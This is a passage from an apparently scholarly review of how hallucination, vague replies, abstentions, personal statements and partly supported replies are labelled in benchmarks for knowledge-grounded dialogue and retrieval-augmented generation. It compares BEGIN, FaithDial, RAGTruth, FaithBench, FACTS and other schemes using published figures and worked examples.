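| Generic | 27.5% | 6.4% |

The share of generic replies fell by 21.1 points, and the share of unsupported replies rose by 31.2. Raters with a simpler question may have moved vague replies into the unsupported class, but that can't explain the whole change. If all 21.1 points had moved there, the unsupported share would have reached only 60.0%, and the supported share would not have fallen by ten points.

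Too much besides the labels changed between the two versions of BEGIN for a direct comparison. The 2022 replies came from a different mix of systems and datasets, which greatly affects the share of unattributable replies. For example, 30.8% of CTRL-DIALOG's replies were unattributable, compared with 70.1% overall, and models trained on TopicalChat produced more unattributable replies than those trained on Wizard of Wikipedia.

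The unit of annotation also changed. In the reply "That's really interesting! He only took up music in his thirties," a rater who judges each sentence separately finds one generic sentence and one contradiction, while a rater who judges the whole reply finds unsupported information. The 2021 rules also let the generic label override hallucination, but the single question used in 2022 does not. Measuring the effect of the labels alone would require applying both schemes to the same replies.

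### Asking first whether, then which kind

A labelling scheme can keep the error types by having evaluators first decide whether a reply contains a hallucination and choose a type only if it does. Disagreements about the type then don't affect the first judgement.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) used this design on 400 real conversations between people and chatbots, each with two questions and two answers. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, then sorted these by what the answer conflicted with: established facts (157), the user's request (85) or the content of the conversation, including the answer itself (9). For example, an answer that described amphetamine when the user had asked how to make it was labelled as conflicting with the request.

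These conversations have no source, so a conflict with the facts means that the answer is false, and the figures don't measure support. The design can still be used for grounded dialogue, but the problem with types remains. Three annotators independently labelled half the conversations and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.591 on the first question. Ren and colleagues report no kappa for the second, so it is unclear how reliable the types are. Of six language models that had to sort the 251 hallucinations by type, Gemma-3-27B did best, with an average F1 of 69.9 weighted by how common each type is, even though its F1 for the smallest type, conflicts with the conversation, was zero.

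Automatic detectors are also better at deciding whether an answer is hallucinated than at naming the type of hallucination. Chen and colleagues had a language model do both for answers about company filings, with eight types to choose from. It was right 95.6% of the time on the first question and 56.1% on the second, compared with 80.2% and 44.7% for an earlier detector. The 95.6% is probably optimistic for practical use, because the model was also given the correct answer, which a detector working for real users would not have. The score for types is low partly because some of the labels are very hard to tell apart, such as "reasoning hallucination", "reasoning errors" and "unsupported inference".

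The current scheme closest to BEGIN's 2021 version is in *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test set of Korean conversations about finance in which a system answers from retrieved passages. The scheme first separates cases by whether the passages and the conversation contain enough to answer the user. If they do, a bad reply can be contradictory, unverifiable, irrelevant or a false refusal. If they don't, the system should decline, and any answer is a "false acceptance".

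K-FinHallu's contradictory and unverifiable labels correspond to BEGIN's contradiction and hallucination. Its irrelevance label resembles BEGIN's off-topic label but depends on whether the reply addresses the user's question. If a user asks where Lamar grew up and the system describes his mixtape, the reply is irrelevant under K-FinHallu even though the passage supports it. BEGIN's off-topic label would not apply, because it concerned information from outside the source.

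Cho and colleagues mostly avoided the boundary problem by starting with faithful conversations and having language models insert an error of a chosen type, which human annotators then checked. This gives cleaner types than sorting the errors that systems make on their own, but anyone who labels real replies still has to sort them. When they tested detectors on more than a yes-or-no judgement, they put contradictory, unverifiable and irrelevant replies and false acceptances into a single hallucination class, much as Dziri and colleagues had done.

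Types are also only useful if researchers convert them consistently from one scheme to another. Yue and colleagues appropriately turned the neutral label of NLI datasets into extrapolatory. To test NLI-based detectors on BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues turned neutral into generic and contradiction into not attributable. A detector that correctly labelled GPT-2's claim about 46,000 metropolitan areas neutral towards the New York passage would then be counted as calling it generic, which is wrong. When Yue and colleagues converted one set of summaries, they mistakenly labelled unsupported claims extrapolatory if they were true and contradictory if they were false, although truth should make no difference under their definitions.

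Labelling smaller pieces of text solves the problem of replies like DoHA's, which contain several kinds of error. In *ToolHACE* (2026), language models mark each faulty stretch of a reply and record whether it contradicts the output of a software tool or adds something that the output lacks. Such detailed labels can always be reduced to coarser ones later. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this with RAGTruth's question-answering data by counting any answer with at least one marked stretch as hallucinated, which covers 1,706 of 5,767 answers (29.6%). Coarse labels can't be turned back into detailed ones, so anyone who wants to find the contradictions in BEGIN's 2022 data has to read the replies again.

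## Vague replies: a class of their own or a failure?

In 2022, Dziri and colleagues merged three of BEGIN's labels but kept the generic label separate. Under their scheme, replies such as "That's nice" and "I don't know about that" are neither supported nor unsupported. Other researchers treat such replies as failures or exclude them from the score, and one team paid people to rewrite them.

### The argument from ordinary talk

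People often say things that carry no information about the topic. They greet each other, show that they are following (back-channelling), admit that they are unsure, or avoid a controversial subject. Dziri and colleagues argue that a measure of hallucination should not treat these basic elements of conversation as harshly as a misleading statement. A scheme that puts "Hello there!" in the same class as GPT-2's claim about 46,000 metropolitan areas treats the two equally harshly.

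Human writers produce vague replies even when their job is to pass on information. *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) sampled three human-written datasets and found that generic replies made up 5.3% of the sample from Wizard of Wikipedia, 12.7% from TopicalChat and 13.2% from CMU-DoG.

The case for a separate label is even stronger for replies that admit ignorance. If a system has only the passage about New York's boroughs and the user asks who the mayor is, it can invent a name or admit that it doesn't know. Dziri and colleagues prefer the admission, because invented content can spread disinformation. But if a binary scheme labels everything without support in the passage as unsupported, both replies get the same label, and a developer who compares systems by that label has no reason to prefer the one that admits ignorance.

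A third label also settles how to mark replies such as "Sounds fun!", which AIS evaluators could defend as either supported or unsupported.

### Getting a good score by saying little

The obvious objection to vague replies is that they give no information to a user who asks for it. Jacovi and colleagues warn that a system can earn a high factuality score with short, evasive responses. In one of their examples, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a research report, and the system responds that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. In another, a user asks what caused the Great Depression and is told that it was a difficult time with many causes and effects. The documents support both responses, but neither is useful to the user.

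The results of *The FACTS Leaderboard* suggest how large the effect can be. In one of its tests, models answer 2,104 factual questions from memory, so the test measures whether the answers are true, not whether a source supports them. But a model can decline to answer, as in grounded dialogue. The last column below is 100% minus the first two, and includes any answers the automatic grader could not decide on.

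| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 14.4% | 69.9% |

GPT-5 mini gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly five times as many questions correctly. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast gave almost the same number of correct answers, but Grok 4 Fast was wrong four times as often. Neither number is enough to compare the models without the share of questions they declined. This is a reason to count vague replies, and to count them separately from wrong answers.

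A further objection is that vagueness has no exact boundary. The response about the Great Depression would probably be generic under BEGIN. The response about wind energy states that wind is renewable, so a rater could fairly call it fully attributable. Careful raters could disagree about many replies that fall between these two.

### What BEGIN's generic label concealed in 2021

A generic reply in BEGIN is supposed to convey nothing, but Dziri and colleagues report that 78% of the generic replies in its 2021 development set might contain hallucinated information. That 78% makes up just over a fifth of the whole set.

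The overlap comes from the order in which they turned the raters' answers into a label:

1. The rater scores from 1 to 5 whether the reply is about the same topic as the source. If the score is 3 or lower, the rater also says whether the reply is generic, off-topic, both or neither. An answer of generic or off-topic settles the label.
2. If the reply has no label yet and contains personal experiences or opinions, or information that the source does not fully support, it becomes a hallucination.
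3. If it still has no label and contradicts the source, it becomes a contradiction.
4. If the source supports all the information, it becomes an entailment.

The procedure stops at the first label it assigns, so once a rater has called a reply generic, the ratings for support do not affect its label. In one published example, the source describes skiing and the user mentions a brother who skis professionally. The system's reply, "I have never tried skiing", is labelled generic. In another, the source describes cheerleading, and the system's claim to have a lot of experience cheering for its team at the Olympics is labelled a hallucination. Both replies make personal claims that their sources don't address, so the skiing reply would also have been labelled a hallucination if it had reached the second step.

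As well as including specific personal claims, the 2021 label could miss vague remarks that were on topic. A rater can choose "generic" only after giving the reply a low score for topic. If a system given the skiing passage replies "Skiing is such a fun sport", a rater will probably give it a 5 for topic. The reply then moves on to the second step, where it counts as a hallucination because it expresses an opinion.

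Dziri and colleagues say only that the generic replies "might" contain hallucinated information, and their definition of hallucination includes opinions. "That's cool" is an opinion of a sort, so some of the overlap may consist of harmless acknowledgements. The 78% therefore does not mean that more than three-quarters of the generic replies contained invented facts. Even so, anyone who uses the 2021 data should not assume that a generic reply is free of unsupported content.

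*FAITHDIAL* reverses the order. Workers first say whether a reply contains anything that the source does not support. If it doesn't, and it also contains nothing that the source does support, they label it generic. A reply with an invented fact therefore can't be labelled generic. However, the form's list of unsupported content includes opinions, feelings and "acknowledging information from the SEEKER" (the user). A worker who takes "That's nice" as an opinion will mark it as hallucination and never reach the generic option.

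Any fixed order has this weakness, because one property must take precedence when a reply has two. The alternative is to ask about each property separately and accept any combination of answers. The invented replies below all respond to the question about New York's mayor.

| Reply | Contains supported information | Contains unsupported information | Admits not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What a good question!" | No | No | No |
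| "I'm not sure." | No | No | Yes |
| "I'm not sure, but the city has five boroughs." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I'm not sure, but I think he lives in Queens." | No | Yes | Yes |

A rater who had to pick one label might reasonably call the last reply generic, but the separate answers record both the admission and the unsupported claim. Researchers can then decide which combinations to treat as failures, and change their minds later without new annotation. The drawback is that raters must make more judgements. The 2022 version of BEGIN used three raters for each of 12,288 replies, which required about 37,000 judgements. Three questions per reply would have required over 110,000, although each judgement would have been simpler.

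### FaithDial: admit ignorance, then offer something

FaithDial takes a different approach to vague replies by trying to get rid of them. It is an edited version of part of Wizard of Wikipedia, with 5,649 conversations, and the wizard is now a bot that may use only the source. Ten trained crowdworkers edited the replies under these rules:

- If a reply contains unsupported information, replace it with information from the source. Paraphrase the source instead of copying it.
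- If the source can't answer the user's question, admit ignorance and then present something that the source does contain.
- If a reply is merely generic, such as "That's nice", add content from the source.

The editors could keep an acknowledgement as long as something followed it. In one conversation, the user is afraid of sharks and asks whether the wizard surfs. The source explains what surfing is. In the original reply, the wizard claims to love surfing. In the edited reply, it says that it can't surf because it is a virtual bot, sympathises about the sharks, and explains how a surfer rides a wave.

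Workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. They also changed 28.1% of the user's turns, mostly because those turns no longer followed from what the wizard had just said. Three new workers then judged 500 edited replies. By majority vote, 94.4% were faithful, meaning supported, and the other 5.6% were hallucinated, so none were purely generic. In the original conversations, only 20.9% of replies were faithful and 71.4% contained hallucinations. The rest were generic or failed to respond properly to the user.

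The second rule applied often. A linguist examined 400 replies from 45 of the edited conversations and found that 48% of the conversations contained something the source could not answer. Half of the wizard's admissions of ignorance responded to factual questions about the topic, 30% to personal questions and 20% to opinions. This is hardly surprising, since FaithDial keeps the short sources of the original. A system that could draw on a whole manual would presumably need the rule less.

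Dziri and colleagues then tested whether models learn this behaviour. Three people rated each of 200 replies from eight versions of T5. They answered the two AIS questions and marked each unsupported reply as hallucinated or generic. They scored faithful replies for cooperativeness from 1 to 4. The table covers five of the versions.

| Model | Training data | Hallucinated | Generic | Cooperativeness |
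|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% | 2.2% | 2.97 |
| T5 with loss truncation | Wizard of Wikipedia | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.87 |
| T5 | FaithDial | 23.2% | 1.4% | 3.63 |
| T5 with loss truncation | FaithDial | 24.2% | 0.9% | 3.59 |
| T5 with InfoNCE | FaithDial | 19.9% | 0.9% | 3.79 |

Loss truncation removes the training examples with the highest loss, since these are often noisy. InfoNCE trains a model to distinguish faithful replies from hallucinated ones.

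When plain T5 was trained on FaithDial, hallucination fell by more than half and the share of replies in the generic column fell slightly, so the model did not improve by making more small talk, which is the main worry about vague replies. The first question may have screened out some very vague replies, but at most 7% of any model's replies failed it. The generic column does not show how often the models admitted ignorance, because an admission followed by a supported fact counts as faithful.

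In a separate test of admissions, three annotators judged replies to 200 questions whose answers were not in the source. They rated 83.2% of replies appropriate for T5 trained on FaithDial with InfoNCE, against 33.3% for T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia with loss truncation. The models differ in both data and training method, so the 50-point gap can't be credited to the edited data alone. The table suggests that the data mattered more. Switching to FaithDial while keeping loss truncation cut hallucination by 18.3 points, whereas replacing loss truncation with InfoNCE on the same data cut it by only 4.3. However, those figures cover replies in general and may not hold for unanswerable questions.

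### Is "I am a bot" faithful?

FaithDial's labels do not quite follow its own definition. In one published example, the source describes the work of a paramedic, and the user asks whether the system has considered becoming one. A model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia replies that it is a nurse, which Dziri and colleagues label hallucination. When a model trained on FaithDial replies "I am a bot so I can't be a paramedic" and then describes the job, they label the reply faithful.

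In their formal definition, a reply u is faithful to the source K if and only if

there is a non-empty set Γ ⊆ K such that Γ ⊨ u

The source must contain one or more facts that entail the reply. The description of a paramedic's work would be just as true if the speaker were a human with a career in medicine, so it does not entail "I am a bot", and the reply as a whole fails. The claim to be a nurse fails for the same reason. The first reply is true and the second is false, but support labels are not meant to reflect that difference.

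One way to repair this is to treat the system's role as part of the source. FaithDial's instructions define the wizard as a bot, so "The speaker is a bot" could be added to K. The first half of the sentence would then follow from K, but the second half would still need the premise that bots can't be paramedics, which an evaluator could accept as common knowledge.

The other fix is to exempt disclaimers and acknowledgements from the test and judge only the rest of the reply. This seems closer to what happened in practice. Another reply labelled faithful opens with "Oh, cool!", which no source entails, and then reports that merchants and bankers wore green in the Middle Ages. The exemption is sensible, but the instructions should state and limit it. Without a limit, a rater could excuse the claim about the nurse as a harmless remark about the speaker.

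The 94.4% figure is therefore based on the looser, practical rule. It would be lower under the formal definition, because every reply like the one about surfing would fail.

### Acknowledgement, abstention and vagueness

Much of the disagreement arises because the generic label covers three kinds of reply that have little in common except that they contain few facts.

| Kind of reply | Example | What decides whether it is acceptable |
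|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "That's nice." | Whether it fits the user's last turn |
| Abstention | "I don't know about that." | Whether the source contains the answer |
| Vague remark on the topic | "The city has a long and rich history." | Whether the user asked for something specific |

An acknowledgement contains no claims to verify. It is a good response when a user has just mentioned a holiday in Rome, but useless when the user has asked for a train time.

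An abstention makes a claim that an evaluator can sometimes check. An evaluator can check "The passage doesn't name the mayor" by reading the passage. "I don't know" is harder to check because it describes the system, and no passage can confirm what a model learned in training. For grounded dialogue, it is more useful to check whether the source had the answer. If it did, the abstention is a mistake, which K-FinHallu labels a false refusal.

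A passage can fully support a vague remark on its topic or not support it at all. The New York passage covers one merger and five boroughs, so it hardly shows that the city's history is rich. Labelling the remark generic doesn't indicate whether the passage supports it or whether the user wanted more.

A developer needs to know whether a system's vague replies are abstentions or acknowledgements. If a system abstains too often, it may need better search. If it responds to direct questions with acknowledgements, it probably needs different training. In 2022, 6.4% of the replies in BEGIN were generic, and these could be mostly abstentions or mostly acknowledgements.

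*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an assessment of AI tools for legal research, similarly combines categories. Its annotators recorded stock refusals separately from irrelevant or unhelpful answers, but the final analysis groups both under "Refusal". A lawyer would want to distinguish a tool that declines to answer from one that answers a different question. At least the annotations here preserve the difference, so the researchers could still separate the two.

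### How recent benchmarks treat abstention

Newer benchmarks mostly single out abstention and leave the other two kinds of vague reply without a label.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 hallucination detection methods on 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini uses reference answers to label each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The main score excludes abstentions and measures how well a detector ranks hallucinations above correct responses. This keeps a debatable class from distorting the comparison, but it also means the score does not penalise a detector that flags every "I don't know", even though users would notice these false alarms.

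The instructions to GPT-4o-mini are also ambiguous when the correct answer is that something is unknown. Under these instructions, a response is correct if it matches an acceptable answer, and an abstention if it states explicitly that the model does not know. In one worked example, the question is about the core temperature of a distant planet, the acceptable answer is "Unknown", and the response is that there is not enough data to tell. This response satisfies both rules, but Li and colleagues present it as an abstention. A model that correctly recognises an unanswerable question therefore gets neither credit nor a penalty.

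Wrong answers that express doubt are another problem for labelling. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. One of its two datasets, HalluScore, contains responses from 17 models to 827 questions. Its guidelines define hallucinations as false or unsupported claims presented as fact. If a wrong answer expresses hesitation or admits insufficient knowledge, annotators treat it as an error and not a hallucination. Since the dataset has only two labels, such answers are classed as non-hallucinated, along with correct ones.

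The reasoning is understandable, because a user can discount an answer that comes with a warning. But a developer could exploit the rule by having a model begin every answer with "I'm not certain, but". The hallucination rate would fall, even though users would receive the same false dates and names as before. The rule also works poorly for grounded dialogue. If the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1911" has no more support than a plain "1911". It would be safer to record hedging separately, without changing the support label.

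The guidelines for the competition's second dataset, HalluTruthQA, include no such exception. They define a response as hallucinated if it contains at least one incorrect or unsupported claim. Two of the competition's tasks used both datasets for training but only HalluScore for the final test, so detectors could learn to label a hedged mistake as a hallucination and then be marked wrong for it in the test. The winner of one of these tasks fell from a ROC AUC of 94.1 in development to 77.2 in the test (on a scale where 100 is perfect). Alansari and colleagues attribute such drops to the harder questions in HalluScore. The difference in guidelines may also have contributed, depending on how many wrong answers were hedged.

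FACTS Grounding (Jacovi and colleagues) handles vague responses in a separate step. Three models judge whether a response is supported, and the instructions for two of them give opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers their own label, so "Enjoy your fruit!" doesn't count against the response. This rule alone would let a purely polite response pass. The judges therefore also check whether the response sufficiently addresses the request, and it is ineligible if all three judge that it does not.

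In the published results, the check lowered nine models' average scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash still lost first place, because its score fell from 85.8 to 82.9 while Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental's fell from 85.6 to 83.6.

These small changes may reflect the check more than the models. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 responses with known labels. If "ineligible" is the class the judges had to find, which is the only reading that fits such small drops, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the ineligible responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 74% and GPT-4o missed 81%. A response is ruled ineligible only if all three judges agree, so together they caught at most the 19% that GPT-4o caught. Jacovi and colleagues required unanimity to remove only the worst responses and keep the focus on grounding. The check should therefore stop blatant evasion, but a moderately vague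 response will usually get through.

### When guessing pays

A scheme that treats abstention as a failure also encourages developers to build systems that guess. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a model should always guess, because even a poor guess is sometimes right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* makes this point about its own accuracy score and compares two OpenAI models. On questions that models must answer from memory, o3 answered 57.0% correctly and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3%. So o3 ranks higher on accuracy, although it answered about 41% of the questions incorrectly, against 31% for GPT-5.

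The benchmark also reports accuracy on attempted questions only, where GPT-5 leads 64.3% to 58.2%. That measure has the opposite bias, because a model can raise its score by answering only the easiest questions.

Another solution is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model whose guess has a probability p of being right can expect

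p − c(1 − p)

points from guessing. This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, every guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is at least 75% sure. For the two OpenAI models, any penalty above about 0.13 puts GPT-5 ahead. The right value of c depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which differs between a quiz and a question about medication.

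Evaluators of grounded dialogue often don't need to choose a penalty for abstention, because they can check whether the source contains the answer. "I don't know" is a failure if the source contains the answer and the correct reply if it doesn't. When abstention is correct, the best systems will follow it with something useful from the source, as FaithDial's editors did.

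## Mixed replies, personal statements and replies that miss the question

Many replies combine a fact from the source with something the source doesn't cover, such as an opinion or a detail from memory. Others are fully supported but ignore what the user just said. The labels supported, unsupported and generic describe neither kind well, so Dziri and colleagues gave each its own label in their 2022 audit.

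### The audit's labels and results

Dziri and colleagues studied whether models learn to hallucinate from their training data. They examined human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, then replies from models trained on each collection. Two students with a background in linguistics labelled 200 human replies per collection, and four crowdworkers labelled about 4,000 from Wizard of Wikipedia alone.

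The audit's five labels appear below with published examples from Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The source supports the whole reply | A user wonders where dragons come from. The speaker isn't sure, but knows that they feature in the myths of many cultures. |
| Hallucination | The source can't verify the reply | The source describes time-travel stories. The speaker names a favourite Harry Potter film. |
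| Partial hallucination | The source supports only part of the reply | The speaker agrees with the user about how stories portray romance, then reports from the source that love covers many emotional states. |
| Generic | The reply is vague and conveys no facts | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
| Uncooperative | The source supports the reply, but the reply doesn't fit the conversation | A user who can't find a job asks what the speaker does. The speaker explains what marketing is for. |

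The annotators also recorded what each reply does in the conversation, using six speech acts from a linguistic coding system called Verbal Response Modes. The two most relevant here are disclosure, which reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences, and edification, which gives objective information, as in "Recycling includes items like metal and plastic". The other four are advisement, confirmation, question and acknowledgement. A reply can have more than one label. The Harry Potter reply, for instance, counts as both disclosure and edification.

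The next table gives the students' results for Wizard of Wikipedia. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with control tags meant to steer it towards objective, supported statements. The replies missing from each row were generic.

| Replies from | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.7% | 42.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
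| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

The first two columns add up to a hallucination rate of 62.0% in the human replies. Crowdworkers found 74.4% in a larger sample. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the crowdworkers were probably stricter. Either way, most of the replies contain unsupported content, and a model that imitates these conversations learns from them.

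### What one label per reply hides

Under a binary scheme, similar shares of the human replies and DoHA's are unsupported (62.0% and 68.5%). But about two-thirds of the unsupported human replies also contained something from the source, compared with 42% of DoHA's. CTRL had a far lower hallucination rate than people, at 36.0%, but only 66.5% of its replies conveyed at least some supported content, compared with 74.9% of the human replies.

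A strict label still makes sense for deciding whether to show a reply, because a user who checks one correct detail may trust the invented one beside it. But it is too coarse for finding out what a model does wrong. A middle label helps only a little, since "partial" covers both a reply with one stray remark and a reply with one correct detail among nine invented ones. Some current evaluators use a middle label anyway. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), for example, prompts a language model to choose between supported, partially supported and unsupported.

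The alternative is to label smaller pieces of a reply. Suppose a system given the New York passage replies: "New York City has five boroughs, which merged in 1898. Queens is the largest, and I love walking there." The passage supports the first sentence but nothing in the second.

| Unit | What the annotator records | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | Unsupported | 1 of 1 |
| Sentence | The first is supported, the second is not | 1 of 2 |
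| Claim | The number of boroughs and the year are supported; the size of Queens and the speaker's love of walking are not | 2 of 4 |
| Span | "Queens is the largest" and "I love walking there" | 8 of 19 words |

BEGIN's 2021 version uses sentences as its unit. They are the easiest to separate, but a single sentence can also be mixed. For example, a sentence that starts "I've never heard of stamps, but I do know that…" might continue with a fact taken directly from the source.

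Labelling each claim separately solves that problem. For VISTA, the claim-checking method described earlier, Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics students label 888 claims from 227 replies. A language model proposed the claims, and the students could add, edit or delete them. They marked 418 claims (47%) as verifiable and 213 as lacking evidence. Another 227 were outside the scope of checking, mostly because they were subjective, 22 were abstentions and 8 were contradictions. About 83% of the replies contained at least one claim that wasn't verifiable, judging by the accuracy of a baseline that gives every reply the more common label. Lewis and colleagues included extra abstentions and contradictions, so neither percentage is typical of the systems, but the difference shows how much the results depend on whether claims or whole replies are labelled.

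Claims have the drawback that someone has to write them. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) reports that 42.1% of the statements in DialFact, a dataset for fact-checking dialogue, contain a pronoun, which means many can't be checked without the conversation. The number of claims also depends on how finely the writer divides a sentence, since "Queens is the largest borough" could be one claim or two.

With spans, annotators mark the specific words that are unsupported. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used this method on 17,790 responses from six models. Its tasks were answering questions, describing businesses and summarizing news rather than dialogue, but they also required models to rely on a supplied text. According to one source, 3D ultrasounds work best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and give the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. A model recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best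 pictures". The annotators marked that phrase as a conflict and left the model's correct advice about another type of ultrasound unmarked.

They found at least one such span in 43.1% of responses, and 14,289 spans in all. The ranking of models can depend on whether responses or spans are counted. Each model wrote 2,965 responses. Llama-2-13B had fewer responses with a marked span than the smaller Llama-2-7B (1,677 against 1,832), but more spans in total (3,799 against 3,302). The larger model is therefore better for a user who discards any flawed response, but worse for an editor who has to correct every error.

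Span labels have a weakness too, because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. In the Queens example, one annotator might mark only "the largest" and another the whole clause. Niu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans.

Huang and Lane (2026) found the same difficulty in *SHAM-Bench* when they combined six human-labelled span collections, none of them for dialogue. Their detector, GPT-5-mini, marked at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 human spans, but its boundaries were often far off. When it marked too much, its spans were on average 23 words longer than the human ones. Of the spans that the detector missed completely, another model, GPT-5.4, classified 64% as human labelling errors. No expert checked those classifications, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

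The share of unsupported words also varied widely between collections, averaging 3.0% in RAGTruth's summaries and 46.6% in an older set of summaries. Huang and Lane suggest that differences in models and annotation guidelines both contributed to this gap.

### Additions that do no harm

Queens really is the largest borough by area. Once annotators label spans, they can mark such additions separately without calling them supported.

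Niu and colleagues add an extra mark, "implicit_true", to unsupported content that may be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. They still count this content as hallucination, because models often get details wrong and may have out-of-date knowledge. People who need a more lenient standard for their application can leave the marked spans out of the count.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, built the distinction into their main labels for summaries by ten language models:

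- **Benign:** clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.
- **Unwanted:** clearly a hallucination and not benign, either because it contradicts the passage or because it is neither supported nor true.

Annotators applied these labels to spans, and each summary took the worst label among its spans. Questionable ranked as worse than benign. The rates below are for four of the models and show the effect of counting more labels as hallucination.

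| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 70.5% | 80.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 63.9% | 73.8% | 78.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Phi-3-mini on unwanted content but worse when every addition counted, because 21.3% of its summaries had benign additions and nothing more serious. With only about 60 summaries per model, the difference in the last column is about three summaries, and the difference in the first column is about nine. The rates are much higher than in ordinary use because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

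In 2024, the best detector reached a balanced accuracy (the average recall for the two classes) of 58% on these summaries, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 84.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini-high as the judge.

People found the middle labels difficult too. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 with two classes, consistent and unwanted, but fell to 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third. The benign label requires annotators to judge whether an addition is true and whether a reader would like it, both judgements that a support label is designed to avoid. The benign label may also cover inferences such as George Harrison's age, which AIS counts as supported. A mark like RAGTruth's, which leaves the support label unchanged, seems safer.

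### Personal statements

In the audit of human conversations, personal statements (labelled "disclosure") made up 50.9% of hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia and somewhat more in the other two collections. Leaving them out would have cut Wizard of Wikipedia's hallucination rate from 62.0% to about 30%, assuming those replies contained no other unsupported content. Researchers have differed on whether to count personal statements as hallucination.

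Dziri and colleagues count "I love to take walks in the park" as hallucination in BEGIN. *TRUE* does not require a source to support opinions or chit-chat. But when it converts BEGIN's labels, it treats everything except entailment as inconsistent with the source, so a reply containing that sentence is still labelled inconsistent. For DialFact, *TRUE* uses only replies that contain something to check.

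Detectors can also misjudge replies that contain personal statements. *TRUE* examined 180 examples that at least one of its three best detectors had misjudged. Of these, 62 were dialogue replies, and a personal statement caused the error in 10 of them. One reply opened with "I've never heard of stamps" and went on to give the correct meaning of "philately". Rejecting this reply was an error by the definition in *TRUE*, but the audit's scheme would label it a partial hallucination, so the detectors would have been right to reject it.

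In *DialFact*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) propose first checking whether a reply contains anything to verify. In their example, a user with family in Ireland asks whether the speaker has ever been there. "I haven't been but want to!" is non-verifiable. A reply that says no but adds that Ireland is an island in the north Atlantic is verifiable and supported. One checkable fact is enough to make a reply verifiable, and the personal part doesn't count against it. Verifiable replies are labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Annotators could search Wikipedia for more evidence, so these labels reflect more than whether one supplied text supports the reply.

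Of the 7,666 DialFact replies labelled "not enough information", 3,134 (41%) were personal. A scheme without the first question would have grouped them with unsupported factual claims. The share depends on how Gupta and colleagues wrote and generated the replies, so it doesn't measure how often systems talk about themselves.

Agreement on the first question was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49), partly because statements like "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time" could be opinions or factual claims. BEGIN lists "I think Justin Trudeau won the elections in 2015" with personal and subjective statements. It is phrased as an opinion, but anyone can look up the result.

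Simple filters can also miss personal statements. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) presents an automatic measure that turns a reply into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers. To ignore opinions, the measure discards questions with "I" or "you" as the subject, or with "my" or "your" anywhere. One system replied that purple was its favourite colour and lay between red and blue. The measure generated the question "What is purple?", which passed the filter, and then marked the reply down because the source's answer wasn't "my favorite color".

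Honovich and colleagues suggest that future work divide a reply into chit-chat, personal and factual parts and judge each against its own source of truth. This is better than excluding personal statements altogether. In the audit, GPT-2 answered a question about cinematography by claiming over 15 years of experience in photography. A program has no such experience, and the user could mistake the reply for expert advice. The claim would fail if it were judged against a description of the system.

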